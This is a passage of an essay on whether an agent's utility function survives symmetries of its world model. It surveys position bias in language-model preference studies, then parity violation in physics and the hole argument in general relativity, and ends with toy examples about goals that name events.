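Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, inferred utility functions for 23 language models from their choices between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a set of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot. They asked about each sampled pair 20 times, ten in each order, and averaged the answers. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, they also replaced the option labels A and B with others, such as "Red" and "Blue", and the rankings stayed much the same.

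The order of the options mattered mainly in close decisions. When GPT-4o had to choose between a car and $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders. It consistently chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" is a learned way of expressing indifference. As evidence, they report that averaging over both orders makes the fitted utility functions better at predicting unseen choices. But averaging would improve predictions for any bias towards a letter, whether or not the bias expresses indifference.

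In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested 12 models on pairs of investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a level of risk. In one test, the options labelled A and B were the same portfolio. Their index is 1 if a model gives both letters equal probability and 0 if it always gives the same letter. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.836, while Gemma 4 31B, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite all scored 0.000. Always choosing the same letter costs an investor nothing here, because the portfolios are identical.

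For different portfolios, they correct for position with what is in effect an orbit average. Suppose a model's log-odds of answering "A" are v + b, where v is how much it favours the portfolio in that slot and b is a bonus for the slot itself. Swapping the portfolios changes the log-odds to −v + b. Half the difference between the two values is v, and half their sum is b. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, b decided the choice in none of 1,260 comparisons. When a higher return came with a higher risk, the models picked the same slot in both orders 14% of the time, and when the portfolios were about equally attractive, 42% of the time. This fits the idea that order matters when a model is close to indifferent. But b isn't fixed, since its average for Qwen 3 8B was positive for one selection of portfolios and negative for another.

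Training can remove much of the asymmetry. When Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to be almost neutral towards risk, the model scored 0.606 on the test with identical portfolios. A model trained with an objective that also penalised sensitivity to position scored 0.994.

Order effects are still common in newer models. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) asked four models which of two qualities, such as honesty or pride, a future update should improve. Swapping the options changed the winner in 18.8% of decisive pairs for GPT-5.6-Terra, 19.8% for Gemma4-31B, 43.8% for Qwen3.8-27B and 46.2% for Claude-Sonnet-5. Yazan counted a pair as a tie when the two orders disagreed, which prevents position from creating a false winner but makes the rankings less precise.

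Averaging can also mislead when position matters more for some options than for others. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines whether language models favour their own text. Position decided 72% of Llama 3.1 70B's comparisons involving its own product descriptions, but only 26% of those involving other models' descriptions. Each such choice pulls the average towards one half, so the model seemed to favour its own text much less than other models' text. The difference almost disappeared among comparisons that had the same result in both orders.

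No single correction works for every model, because option order can affect them in opposite directions. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) reports a test of how much weight models give to other people's payoffs. Reversing the options lowered the scores of GPT-5.4-Nano and Gemma-4-31B but raised GPT-5.4's. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports position bias in strong reward models too. Reward models score answers during the training of other models, so they are the closest thing here to an explicit utility function, and their position bias means that U(gx) ≠ U(x). Models trained on those scores could acquire the bias.

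Passing the test doesn't show that a model has stable preferences. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, put the same choices to five models as part of different tasks, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. In comparisons between countries, about 80% of the choices were the same in both orders. Even among those, changing the task significantly shifted the models' preferences in 37% of the 300 cases tested. In a separate experiment on trade-offs between outcomes, such as lives in different regions, the rate at which a model would exchange one for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. However, a change of task is less clearly a symmetry than a change of order, which gives no information about the options. The task may give a model a legitimate reason to answer differently, for instance because a Reddit post has different readers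 from a school essay.

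## Left, right and whether a symmetry is exact

Even when a utility function fails the test, facts about the world may determine which translation is correct, because the agent's model may have a symmetry that the world lacks. For example, physicists generally assumed until 1957 that the laws of physics would work equally well in a mirror-image world, but an experiment on radioactive cobalt showed that they would not.

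Suppose an agent wants as many right-handed screws as possible. (A screw is right-handed if turning it clockwise drives it away from you, as with nearly all ordinary screws.) The agent's world model records the distances between all particles, and its laws are the same in a mirror. Reflecting the model turns every right-handed screw into a left-handed one and vice versa. If there are R right-handed and L left-handed screws, the agent's utility U is R before the reflection and L after it. U is therefore not invariant, and it has two rival translations, one of which would lead the agent to make left-handed screws. The average of the two is (R + L)/2, and an agent with that utility function would value both kinds of screw equally.

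### Kant's hand

An object is chiral, or handed, if no combination of shifts and rotations can make it coincide with its mirror image. *Through the Looking Glass and What Immanuel Found There* (Huggett 2024) explains that in ordinary flat space, the chiral objects are exactly those without a plane of mirror symmetry. Hands and screws are chiral and bricks are not. Whether an object is chiral also depends on the space it is in. The letter F is chiral on a flat page but not in three dimensions, where it can be turned over. On a Möbius strip, an F that slides once around the strip comes back as its mirror image. If our space had a twist like that, the agent could turn left-handed screws into right-handed ones by sending them all the way around it, and its goal would make little sense.

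Immanuel Kant noticed in 1768 that the distances between the parts of a hand are the same for a left hand and a right hand. He then imagined that the first thing created was a single human hand. He thought it must be either left or right, because otherwise it would fit equally well on both sides of a human body. Since the distances don't determine which it is and nothing else exists, he concluded that handedness depends on a relation to space itself, and that space must exist independently of the things in it.

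Relationists, who think space is only a system of relations between bodies, have a reply that Huggett calls the fitting account. Two hands have the same handedness if one could move to coincide with the other. This sorts hands into two classes, and we choose by convention which one to call "left". A lone hand matches only itself, so it is neither left nor right. If a perfectly symmetric body then appears, the hand will match one of the body's two hands, and there is no further fact about whether that one is the left. If one of the body's hands wears a ring, the lone hand could match either the ringed hand or the bare one, and it doesn't determine which. Huggett sees no problem with this, because the lone hand doesn't determine how far away the body will appear either, and nobody invents an extra property of the hand to explain the distance.

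Huggett doesn't discuss utility functions, but the fitting account implies that the screw agent can't compare possible worlds by their right-handed screws without a reference object in each world, such as its own right hand. Objects in different possible worlds have no spatial relations to each other, so there is no fact about whether a screw in one world has the same handedness as a screw in another. The agent also needs a convention that links screws to hands, and Huggett points out that we could just as well have used the opposite one. Kant's absolute space would give the agent's goal a meaning even in a world that contained only screws. But it wouldn't help the agent in practice, because Kant also thought that we can't perceive a hand's relation to space directly and have to compare the hand with other bodies.

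The agent also needs something asymmetric inside it. Huggett imagines a person whose body and brain are perfectly mirror-symmetric and whose brain follows deterministic, mirror-symmetric laws. Someone shines a light on the person's left hand, and the person thinks "left". If the light shines on the right hand instead, the starting conditions are mirrored, and so is everything that then happens in the brain. The parts of the brain therefore have the same relations to each other in both cases. If those relations determine what the person thinks, the person thinks "left" again and is wrong.

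Any asymmetry in the brain could prevent this. On the same assumptions, an agent that sorts screws reliably must have a handed part somewhere in its body or memory. That part can serve as a standard when the agent changes its model, as long as both the old and new models include it.

### Explaining "right" by radio

In 1964 the science writer Martin Gardner described the Ozma problem, a version of Kant's puzzle named after Project Ozma, an early search for radio signals from other civilisations. Two civilisations have learned to talk by radio but can't observe any object in common. How can one explain "left" to the other?

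In Scientific American's *A Galactic Challenge*, aliens send us the blueprint of a spacecraft as a list of three-dimensional coordinates. The craft has to fly with a right-handed twist, or it will disintegrate. We can reconstruct every distance from the coordinates, but we don't know whether the aliens arrange their three axes as we do, so we may build the mirror image. The screw agent has the same problem if its new model records only distances.

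Scientific American's *Galactic Challenge, Part II* recounts a similar story that Richard Feynman told students at Cornell in 1964. A Martian on the telephone wants to know what we look like. We can give our height as a multiple of the size of a hydrogen atom, which is the same everywhere. But when we say that the heart is on the left, the Martian asks which side that is. We might suggest dissolving beet sugar in water, because the solution always rotates polarised light in the same direction. But the Martian has no beets, and any sugar on Mars may be the mirror-image kind.

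The handedness of sugar is contingent, meaning the laws of physics would have allowed the opposite. The same goes for the amino acids in proteins, which are almost all left-handed in life on Earth. An organism with right-handed amino acids should work just as well if the rest of its chemistry were reflected too. Forman (1982), in *Parity*, adds the position of the heart and the winding of the intestines to the list. Contingent asymmetries can still define left and right for anyone who has access to the same objects. Any bacterium on Earth could serve as the standard, but someone without access to one could not learn which side is left from a description sent by radio.

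If we relax the rules and allow shared objects, the problem becomes easy. Scientific American's *Galactic Challenge Part III* collects readers' solutions:

- Three galaxies that don't lie in one plane with our own can define three labelled axes.
- The rotation of the Milky Way defines a handedness once both sides agree that the Andromeda galaxy is "up".
- The radio signal can itself be the shared object. In a circularly polarised wave, the electric field turns like a corkscrew as the wave advances, and we can tell the aliens that this is what we mean by right-handed.

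An agent that adopts a new model of its own surroundings can use this kind of solution, because its screws stay where they are when the model changes. The agent only has to recognise one screw in both models.

### The cobalt experiment

Without a shared object, we need a law of physics that treats left and right differently. Nobody knew of one in 1956, when Lee and Yang examined the evidence in *Question of Parity Conservation in Weak Interactions*. They were trying to explain why two particles that seemed to be the same, with nearly identical masses and lifetimes, decayed into products of opposite parity. The parity of a quantum state is +1 if reflection leaves the state as it is and −1 if reflection reverses its sign. If the laws are mirror-symmetric, a single particle can't decay into both kinds of product.

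Lee and Yang found good evidence of mirror symmetry for the strong and electromagnetic forces, but none either way for the weak force, which causes these decays and many kinds of radioactivity. The many earlier experiments on radioactive decay had measured only quantities that are the same in a mirror, so they would have given the same results whether or not the symmetry was exact. An agent could make the same mistake about its own model if it trusts a symmetry because a lot of evidence fits it, when none of that evidence could have revealed a violation.

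They proposed lining up nuclei so that they all spin in the same direction, and counting the electrons that come out at each angle θ to the spin. The number should be proportional to

(1 + α cos θ) sin θ,

where mirror symmetry requires α to be zero. Forman explains why. Suppose that the nuclei spin anticlockwise, seen from above, and that most of the electrons go down. In an upright mirror the nuclei spin clockwise, but most of the electrons still go down. If the laws were mirror-symmetric, both spins would have to send most of the electrons down. But we can also turn the original nuclei upside down, which makes them spin clockwise and sends most of the electrons up. The only way to avoid a contradiction is for equal numbers to go up and down.

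Few physicists expected a violation of left-right symmetry. According to the American Physical Society, Feynman called it "unlikely, but possible" and later bet a friend $50 against it.

Chien-Shiung Wu and four physicists at the US National Bureau of Standards carried out the test and reported it in *Experimental Test of Parity Conservation in Beta Decay* (Wu, Ambler and colleagues, 1957). They grew a layer of crystal containing cobalt-60, about 0.05 mm thick, on top of a crystal of cerium magnesium nitrate. They lined up the nuclei with a vertical magnetic field and cooled the crystal to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, because heat would have disordered the nuclear spins. A detector 2 cm above the cobalt counted electrons. Two others counted gamma rays to measure the alignment, since aligned nuclei emit gamma rays unevenly. Wu and colleagues then repeated the measurement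 with the field reversed.

More electrons reached the detector when the spins pointed away from it. The difference disappeared over about six minutes as the crystal warmed up, along with the unevenness in the gamma rays. Wu and colleagues put α at about −0.4, so roughly three electrons left on the side opposite to the spin for every two on the other side. They estimated that the nuclei were only about 60% polarised, which implies a magnitude of at least 0.7 for perfect alignment. As a check, they dried a drop of cobalt solution on a plastic disk in the same housing, where the nuclei wouldn't get cold enough to align, and saw no large asymmetry. Garwin, Lederman and Weinrich confirmed the violation almost immediately in the decay of muons, where the coefficient corresponding to α was about −1/3.

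We can now explain "right-handed screw" by radio. The listener sets up the cobalt experiment and turns a screw in the direction the nuclei rotate. If the screw advances away from the side where most of the electrons come out, it is right-handed. Lee, Yang and Lev Landau also suggested a possible reason for the asymmetry, which Feynman described in a 1957 article for Caltech. Each of these decays emits a neutrino, and perhaps neutrinos can spin in only one direction around their line of motion. Neutrinos would then be like screws that all have the same handedness.

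### Antimatter and kaons

The recipe works only if the listener is made of ordinary matter. Physicists use C for the transformation that exchanges particles with antiparticles, P for the one that reflects space, and T for the one that reverses time. Wu and colleagues noted that, by Lee and Yang's analysis, their result violated C as well as P. *CP Violation in K0L Decays* (Lin, 2024) recounts that the combination CP still appeared to be an exact symmetry after that. If CP is exact, anticobalt emits most of its positrons (the antiparticles of electrons) on the same side as its spin. A listener made of antimatter would then follow our instructions perfectly and produce left-handed screws. We couldn't prevent this by specifying "electrons", because the listener would take the word to mean the light particles in its own atoms, which are positrons.

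Physicists found in 1964 that CP isn't exact either. The evidence came from neutral kaons, short-lived particles with two forms, one of which lasts much longer than the other. The long-lived kaon can decay into a positron, a negative pion and a neutrino, or into an electron, a positive pion and an antineutrino. CP exchanges these two outcomes, so they would be equally common if it were exact, but the first is slightly more common. Lin gives the difference as 0.332% of the total, with an uncertainty of 0.006 percentage points. At that rate, 100,000 of these decays would yield about 50,166 positrons and 49,834 electrons. The KTeV collaboration analysed 298 million decays for *A Measurement of the KL Charge Asymmetry*, but the excess would reach three standard deviations with about 800,000.

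The decay of long-lived kaons completes the recipe, because laboratories made of matter and of antimatter would produce the same long-lived kaons. We can ask the listener which of the two light charged particles is more common among the decay products. If it is the kind in the listener's own atoms, the listener is made of antimatter and should reverse the result of the cobalt experiment.

Physicists have since seen CP violation in other particles. They have also observed it for the first time in the decays of baryons, the family that includes protons and neutrons. But it is still rare, and Gilman (2026) notes in *Time-integrated CP asymmetries in meson and baryon decays* that physicists have observed it only when the weak force changes one type of quark into another.

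### What CPT leaves open

The combination of all three transformations, CPT, still appears to be an exact symmetry. Quantum field theory implies this under very general assumptions, and experiments so far agree. *Measurement of the charge asymmetry for the K_S → πeν decay* (2018) describes one test, which compares the charge asymmetries of the short-lived and long-lived kaons. A difference between them would be evidence against CPT. The Particle Data Group's *Tests of Discrete Space-Time Symmetries* (2026) lists the short-lived kaon's asymmetry as −0.4% ± 0.6%. That is compatible with the long-lived kaon's 0.332%, but the test isn't very demanding. The same tables report a violation of T on its own, in the way neutral kaons turn into their antiparticles and back.

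If we take the whole history of our world, exchange particles with antiparticles, reflect it and run it backwards, the result obeys the same laws but has left-handed screws where our world has right-handed ones. So the laws alone still leave two translations of the screw agent's goal, as they would if every mirror image were allowed. The two cases differ in how much the agent needs to know to choose between the translations. The following table shows what it needs to know, as derived from the symmetries. Each item in the last column would be enough, given the appropriate experiments.

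| Period | Symmetries believed exact | What could settle "right" |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1957 | C, P, T and all their combinations | A handed object |
| 1957 to 1964 | CP, T and CPT | A handed object, or knowing which particles are matter |
| Since 1964 | CPT | A handed object, knowing which particles are matter, or the direction of time |

The direction of time is easy to share. Anyone who receives our message after we send it distinguishes past from future the same way we do, which is why the cobalt and kaon recipes solve the Ozma problem. An agent that remembers its past also has a direction of time that it can carry from one model to the next.

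An asymmetry that looks like a law could be contingent. Before the cobalt experiment, Lee and Yang raised the possibility that there are two kinds of proton, one right-handed and one left-handed, and that our part of the universe happens to contain mostly one kind. The laws would then be mirror-symmetric, and a distant listener made of the other kind would see the opposite result. Lee and Yang considered this speculative, but it means that experiments in one region can't completely establish that an asymmetry holds everywhere.

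Philosophers also disagree about what the cobalt result means for Kant's argument. The puzzle is what makes one decay agree with another if space has no handedness of its own. *Reflections on parity nonconservation* argues that parity-violating laws require space to have a built-in orientation. Pooley (2002), in *Handedness, parity violation, and the reality of space*, thinks that relationists can do without one, but only if they accept a non-local law. Roughly, the law would have to relate the handedness of each decay to that of other decays, however far away. The screw agent doesn't have to settle this disagreement, because the recipe picks out the same screws on either view.

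### How much of this do people care about?

Most people who want right-handed screws want them because their nuts have right-handed threads. A utility function that counts the screws with a matching nut is invariant when we reflect the whole model, because every screw still fits its nut. Both translations then lead to the same choices, so we don't need a cobalt experiment to tell left from right.

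Much of the value people attach to handedness seems to be relational in this way. A left glove is useful to someone with a left hand. A drug molecule works by binding to a receptor in the body, and its mirror image may not bind, but a mirror-image patient would need the mirror-image drug. People who insist on driving on the right mostly want everyone to drive on the same side. We can test whether a preference is relational by imagining everything reflected at once, people included, and asking whether anything would be better or worse. This is the invariance test again, with reflection as the symmetry.

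Mirror-image bacteria are a current example. Nobody has made one, but chemists can build mirror-image versions of some proteins and other biological molecules. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that a complete mirror bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, which recognise microbes partly by the handedness of their molecules. They recommended that nobody create one. Critics have replied that such organisms are far off and that broad restrictions could hold back useful work on mirror-image drugs, which the body breaks down more slowly.

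The two sides disagree about risks and benefits, but neither side's argument depends on right-handed proteins being bad in themselves. On a mirror-image Earth, our ordinary bacteria would be the dangerous ones. An agent preventing this danger could translate its goal as "no bacteria of the opposite handedness to people". That goal stays the same under reflection and refers to something that both models are likely to contain.

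A collector might simply like right-handed screws, whatever they fit. This preference is not invariant under reflection and may be rare, but it is coherent in a world with handed objects or asymmetric laws.

### Carrying "right" into a new model

To translate the collector's goal, an agent needs either a shared object or an asymmetric law. A law that appears only in the new model is not enough. Suppose an agent learned its goal from a mirror-symmetric model and then adopts one that includes the cobalt result. The new model distinguishes between screws that advance towards most of the electrons and screws that advance away from them. But the old model is still mirror-symmetric, so the two translations fit equally well, and the agent can't tell which kind of screw it used to call "right-handed".

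If the agent can find a screw it has already classified in both models, it can work out which handedness in the old model matches which in the new. It could then rewrite its goal in terms of cobalt decay, so that it would not need the screw the next time its model changes. The physicists of 1957 were in this position. They could use the word "right" to describe the asymmetry in the decay because they had their own right hands for reference.

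Objects and laws fail in different ways as references for left and right. Someone could lose the sample screw or replace it with a left-handed one, and the agent would then pursue the wrong goal without noticing. Nobody can tamper with the weak force, but a model that covers only mechanics and electromagnetism omits it, so the model looks mirror-symmetric even though the world isn't. A sample screw is also much cheaper than a cobalt source near absolute zero. An agent with access to both could occasionally use the cobalt to check that the screw is still right-handed.

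## The hole argument and whether symmetric descriptions are one possibility

If a symmetry is exact, we can't use an experiment to choose between the translations it generates. But the symmetric states may be one situation described in two ways, as with the surveyor's two maps, in which case there is no choice to make. Philosophers have examined whether there are one or two situations most closely for general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. According to their best-known argument, the hole argument, anyone who counts two has to give up determinism, the idea that the past and the laws of nature fix the future.

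### What a model of general relativity contains

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hole Argument* (1999) introduces the ingredients of a model one at a time. It starts with a set of events, each a point of space at a single moment. Within any small enough region, we can label the events smoothly with four numbers, and these labels determine which events are neighbours. A set of events organised this way is called a manifold.

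The metric adds information about how far apart two events are and which of them is earlier. It gives the distance or elapsed time between each event and the events infinitesimally close to it. Adding these up along a curve gives the length of a path, or the time a clock would record on a journey. The metric also represents gravity. Finally, matter fields represent what the universe contains. In simple models of the expanding universe, each galaxy is a line through the manifold, and the lines spread apart over time.

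A diffeomorphism is a one-to-one map from the manifold onto itself that is smooth in both directions. We can use it to move the metric and the matter together, as if they were a picture on a rubber sheet stretched over the manifold. Whatever was at event x moves to event ψ(x). A galaxy that was halfway between its two neighbours may now look off-centre in a drawing, but it is still halfway between them because the metric has stretched too. Every clock also shows the same elapsed time for the same journey. Everything that anyone can observe is an invariant quantity like these.

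If the original fields satisfy Einstein's equations, so do the stretched ones. Suppose we treat each whole history that the equations permit as one state of a world model. Then a diffeomorphism is an automorphism of that model, and the orbit of a typical history contains uncountably many others.

### The hole argument step by step

Choose any region of the manifold and call it the hole. Then choose a diffeomorphism that leaves every event outside the hole where it is, moves some of the events inside it, and joins up smoothly at the edge. The argument goes as follows:

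1. Take a solution of Einstein's equations in which a galaxy passes through some event E inside the hole.
2. Apply the diffeomorphism to the metric and the matter. The result is another solution. It is identical outside the hole, but the galaxy now misses E.
3. Let the hole lie entirely in the future. The two solutions then agree about everything that has happened so far, including which event has which properties.
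4. If the two solutions are two possible futures, the laws and the entire past don't determine which of them will happen.

Einstein devised the first version of the hole argument in late 1913. He had been looking for equations of gravity that would hold in every coordinate system, but he couldn't see how such equations would reduce to Newton's theory when gravity is weak. After publishing a compromise theory whose equations didn't hold in every coordinate system, he used the argument to claim that any theory whose equations did would violate what he called the law of causality. His hole was a region without matter, and he asked whether everything outside it would fix the metric inside. The mathematician David Hilbert accepted the argument for a while too.

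In November 1915 Einstein published equations that do hold in every coordinate system, so he needed to explain what was wrong with his argument. He answered that the physical content of a theory consists entirely of coincidences, such as two particles meeting. A diffeomorphism may change the event at which they meet, but not whether they meet. Weatherall (2018), in *Some Philosophical Prehistory of the (Earman-Norton) Hole Argument*, notes that this answer first appears in a letter from December 1915, so Einstein may have found it only after he had his equations.

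For decades, people regarded the hole argument as a simple slip by Einstein. John Stachel argued in 1980 that it was more interesting than that, and in 1987 John Earman and John Norton redirected it against manifold substantivalism, the view that the events of the manifold exist independently of what happens at them. On this view, there is a fact about whether the galaxy passes through E, so the two solutions describe different possibilities. The alternative is Leibniz equivalence, the view that two distributions of fields represent the same physical situation if a diffeomorphism turns one into the other. The name refers to Leibniz's challenge to Samuel Clarke, Newton's defender, to explain what would change if everything in the world were switched from east to west.

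Earman and Norton object to manifold substantivalism because it makes general relativity indeterministic whatever the physics is like, and this indeterminism disappears if we accept Leibniz equivalence. They don't assume that determinism is true. Quantum mechanics, as physicists usually understand it, is indeterministic, and few people reject it for that reason.

One can also accept the indeterminism, on the grounds that it affects only which event has which properties and never the overall pattern. Other philosophers keep the events but deny that the second solution is a further possibility. Tim Maudlin, for example, argues that an event has its place in the metric essentially, so that nothing with different distances to its surroundings could be E. A more popular view is that there are no facts about which event in one possible world is the same as a given event in another. (Philosophers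 call positions of this kind sophisticated substantivalism.)

### When to call a difference surplus

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Norton and his coauthors draw from the hole argument two general grounds for treating part of a theory as surplus structure, which corresponds to nothing in the world. The first is that changing that part makes no difference to anything observation can verify, and the second is that the laws cannot determine it. The identity of the event at which something happens is surplus on both grounds.

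In other cases the two grounds can give different answers. In Newtonian mechanics with absolute space, nobody can observe how fast the whole universe is moving, but the laws determine its future velocity from its present one. Mirror images are a similar case. Reflecting the whole universe changes its past as well as its future, so counting the two universes as different possibilities doesn't threaten determinism. The hole argument therefore doesn't support the claim that a world of right-handed screws and its mirror image are one possibility, and anyone who makes that claim has to rely on the first ground alone.

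To call a difference surplus on the first ground, we need to know that nobody could verify it, not just that the agent can't.

Indeterminism can also be a sign that a theory has too little structure. Weatherall traces Earman's interest in the hole argument to a 1975 talk by Howard Stein about a kind of spacetime that might have suited Leibniz. This spacetime has durations, and distances between simultaneous events, but no standard of straight motion. One of its symmetries leaves the past unchanged but alters the paths of particles from some moment onwards, so the past cannot determine those paths. Earman presented this as an argument for adding a standard of straight motion, which would remove the symmetry. For the hole argument, he and Norton instead recommend recognising fewer differences. An agent that discovers such a symmetry in its world model should consider both remedies.

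Which remedy is appropriate can't be determined from the equations alone. *Deterministic Theories* (Halvorson, Manchak and Weatherall, 2025) discusses an example by Gordon Belot. The theory of electromagnetism can be written in terms of quantities called potentials, which the equations don't fully determine. This is harmless on the usual view, because different potentials can describe the same electric and magnetic fields. But Belot imagines particles called "blips" whose charges and velocities obey the same equations. The velocities of blips are supposed to be real, and the equations don't fully determine them, so the blip theory is indeterministic. Belot concluded that whether a theory is deterministic depends on its interpretation and not only on its mathematics. Halvorson and colleagues reply that the two theories do differ mathematically, because a full statement of each would specify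 which of its models are isomorphic. On either account, a designer who gives an agent only the equations has not told it which states to treat as the same.

### Does the argument use the wrong map?

Weatherall (2014), in *Regarding the "Hole Argument"*, objects that the argument rests on a misuse of mathematics. He begins with the integers under ordinary addition, where 0 is the neutral number because adding it changes nothing. He then defines a new addition, n ⊕ m = n + m − 1, whose neutral number is 1, since n ⊕ 1 = n. The map that takes each n to n + 1 shows that the two systems have the same structure. It is still clear which integer is neutral in each system, and the map matches the two neutral numbers by taking 0 to 1. They seem to conflict only if we match every number with itself, and that matching doesn't preserve addition.

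Weatherall thinks the hole argument makes the same error. The diffeomorphism shows that the two solutions are physically alike, and it matches E with the event through which the galaxy passes in the second solution. The solutions agree everywhere when compared in this way. They disagree only if we match E with itself, and by that standard they are not even observationally equivalent, because an observer at E could be working at a desk in one and falling into a black hole in the other. Weatherall says "one cannot have it both ways", using the first comparison to show that the solutions are equivalent and the second to show that they disagree.

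Pooley and Read (2021), in *On the Mathematics and Metaphysics of the Hole Argument*, reply that the charge of indeterminism doesn't need the second map. The diffeomorphism moves nothing outside the hole, so both ways of matching events agree there. Inside the hole, the argument always matches each event with itself. If Weatherall were right that the solutions then differ observably, the indeterminism would be worse, because the laws would fail to determine observable facts. Pooley and Read don't think the difference is observable, since the diffeomorphism moves the observer along with the desk.

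They illustrate this with identical twins, Alice and Barbara. In one situation, Alice stands on the left in a red hat and Barbara stands on the right in a blue one. In the other, they have swapped both places and hats. An onlooker can't tell which situation is actual, yet there are two. We can say both things without confusing one map with another. The example shows that the position is consistent. But we are sure there are two situations partly because Alice and Barbara have separate histories and could tell us who they are, and events have nothing comparable.

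Pooley and Read are more sympathetic to another of Weatherall's points, which weakens the first of Norton's grounds. Suppose there is a possible world in which everything is three metres further north. I can't detect the difference with any instrument, but I still know which world is mine, because mine is the one in which my desk is *here*. We can give the same reply about events. But this knowledge doesn't help anyone predict which future will happen, so it doesn't weaken the second ground.

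Bradley and Weatherall (2021), in *Mathematical Responses to the Hole Argument*, describe the dispute as being about whether the models contain the identities of points. If they don't, we can't use two isomorphic models to describe two possibilities that differ only in which point is which. Pooley and Read answer that this would limit what we can describe without reducing the number of possibilities. If there are in fact many such possibilities, a theory that can't distinguish between them permits them all, and is still indeterministic. So we can't settle the matter without asking what space and time are. This seems right, but it also means the hole argument works only against someone who already believes in the extra possibilities.

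### Roberts's doubts about Leibniz equivalence

Bryan Roberts, a philosopher of physics, thinks that the hole argument succeeds against manifold substantivalism but that Leibniz equivalence is false as a general principle. He distinguishes a weak version of Leibniz equivalence from a strong one. In the weak version, we could use either of two isomorphic models to represent a given situation, though perhaps not both at once. For example, a map of Manhattan with "east" and "west" exchanged throughout is as good as the usual map if we also swap the meanings of the two words. A substantivalist can accept this. In the strong version, both models can represent the situation at once, under a single reading, which conflicts with substantivalism.

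Roberts's counterexample to the strong version is a flat half-plane that extends forever to the north, east and west but has an edge in the south. Shifting it north maps it onto a part of itself. This part is isomorphic to the whole, but under the same interpretation it represents less, because it leaves out a strip along the edge.

This matters for values. Suppose that identical lamps stand one mile apart in an endless line running north from near the world's southern edge. Removing the southernmost mile and its lamp leaves a world isomorphic to the original, so an agent that always treated isomorphic descriptions as the same situation would be indifferent to the loss. One could reply that the two descriptions are not isomorphic once we include the fact that one is part of the other. But Roberts argues that the people who use a model decide whether to include such facts.

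### Adding a name to the theory

Recent work by Halvorson and colleagues helps clarify what kind of determinism is at stake by comparing two definitions. Under the weaker one, a theory is deterministic if any two histories whose pasts match also match as wholes. Under the stronger one, which Belot formulated in 1995 and then rejected, every way of matching two histories' pasts must extend to exactly one way of matching the whole histories.

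Joseph Melia's example of bald philosophers shows how the two definitions differ. The philosophers sit in a circle, all exactly alike, and it is a law that one of them will grow a single hair. Any two outcomes match as wholes, so the example is deterministic under the weaker definition. But if we match each philosopher with himself at the start, we can't extend that matching to two outcomes in which different philosophers grow the hair. The stronger definition therefore classifies the example as indeterministic, as it intuitively seems to be.

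General relativity satisfies even the stronger definition for a large class of solutions without matter. If we take two such solutions from the hole argument and match each past event with itself, the only way to extend the matching to the future is the diffeomorphism that relates the two solutions.

The indeterminism returns if we add names. Halvorson and colleagues imagine a student who announces that in every model "Bob" will refer to some particular event. This is allowed, but it creates a new theory. No law connects being Bob with anything else, so the new theory can't predict what will happen at Bob.

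In some spacetimes, every event can be named by its curvature. *Determinism and Asymmetry in General Relativity* (Manchak, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a spacetime so irregular that each event has a unique combination of curvature properties. The paper leaves open how many physically realistic spacetimes are like this. Unlike "Bob", a name based on curvature moves with the curvature under a diffeomorphism.

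*What Price Fiber Bundle Substantivalism?* (2025) defends the mainstream view that mathematical care does not dissolve the hole argument and that Einstein's appeal to coincidences resolves it. The paper argues that a theorem about maps that preserve the metric cannot block the argument, because the argument concerns a much wider class of diffeomorphisms. *Lecture Notes on Symmetry Reduction via the Dressing Field Method* (2026) gives the same resolution in a form that physicists can calculate with, using variables that describe the fields only in relation to one another.

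### Three events and a utility function

None of these works discusses utility functions, but we can derive the consequence for them from a toy world with three events. Event p is happening now, and q and r are in the future. The toy world's laws guarantee that a flash will occur at exactly one of q and r, in whichever colour the agent chooses at p. Nothing else distinguishes q from r.

If the agent chooses red, there are two solutions, one with a red flash at q and one with it at r. Exchanging q and r turns each solution into the other and leaves p unchanged, so this is a small hole argument, with q and r as the hole. The example also satisfies the stronger definition of determinism, because only one matching of the two solutions pairs the flash in one with the flash in the other.

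Now give the agent a utility function that refers to the events by name:

| Future | Utility | Orbit average |
|---|---|---|
| Red flash at q | 6 | 3 |
| Red flash at r | 0 | 3 |
| Blue flash at q | 2 | 2 |
| Blue flash at r | 2 | 2 |

If the agent chooses red, the future is worth either 6 or 0. The present state, the laws and the agent's choice don't determine which, and nobody can find out afterwards, because everyone sees a red flash either way. A programmer who knew about a hidden door could tell the agent which end of the corridor mattered, but no programmer can point to q. The agent also can't mark q in advance, the way it could keep a sample screw, because the exchange would move the mark along with the flash.

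If Leibniz equivalence holds, the two red futures are one future, which can't be worth both 6 and 0. The agent then needs a single value for "a red flash". The average is a natural choice, but it doesn't follow from the hole argument.

If manifold substantivalism is true, the utility function is coherent, but the agent faces a strange decision. The laws give no probabilities for q and r. If the agent considers them equally likely, it will choose red, as if it used the averages. If it cautiously prefers the option with the best worst case, it will choose blue. It would then give up a flash worth 3 on average for one worth 2, to avoid a risk that no one could observe.

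A utility function that names events has the same effect as adding "Bob" to the theory. It leaves the value of the future undetermined, even though the physics can be as deterministic as before.

Ordinary goals avoid this problem because they refer to events through what happens at them. Someone who wants a train to arrive when the station clock shows noon wants two things to coincide, and a diffeomorphism preserves the coincidence. A designer who specifies a goal by coordinates runs a greater risk. *The Hole Argument for Reference Frames* (2024) connects the hole argument to the difficulty of defining local observables in general relativity, meaning quantities measurable at a particular place and time. Four coordinates don't identify a place and time until we tie them to physical things, such as clocks and radio beacons. If the agent's utility function includes those things, its goal stays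 the same however we spread the fields over the manifold.

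## Transforming a part of the world and transforming all of it

The hole argument is about a whole universe, but an agent's model usually covers only part of one. Two states of a part can look the same from inside and still differ in how the part relates to everything else. People often care about those relations, so an agent that merges the two states can lose information its utility function depends on.

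### Galileo's ship

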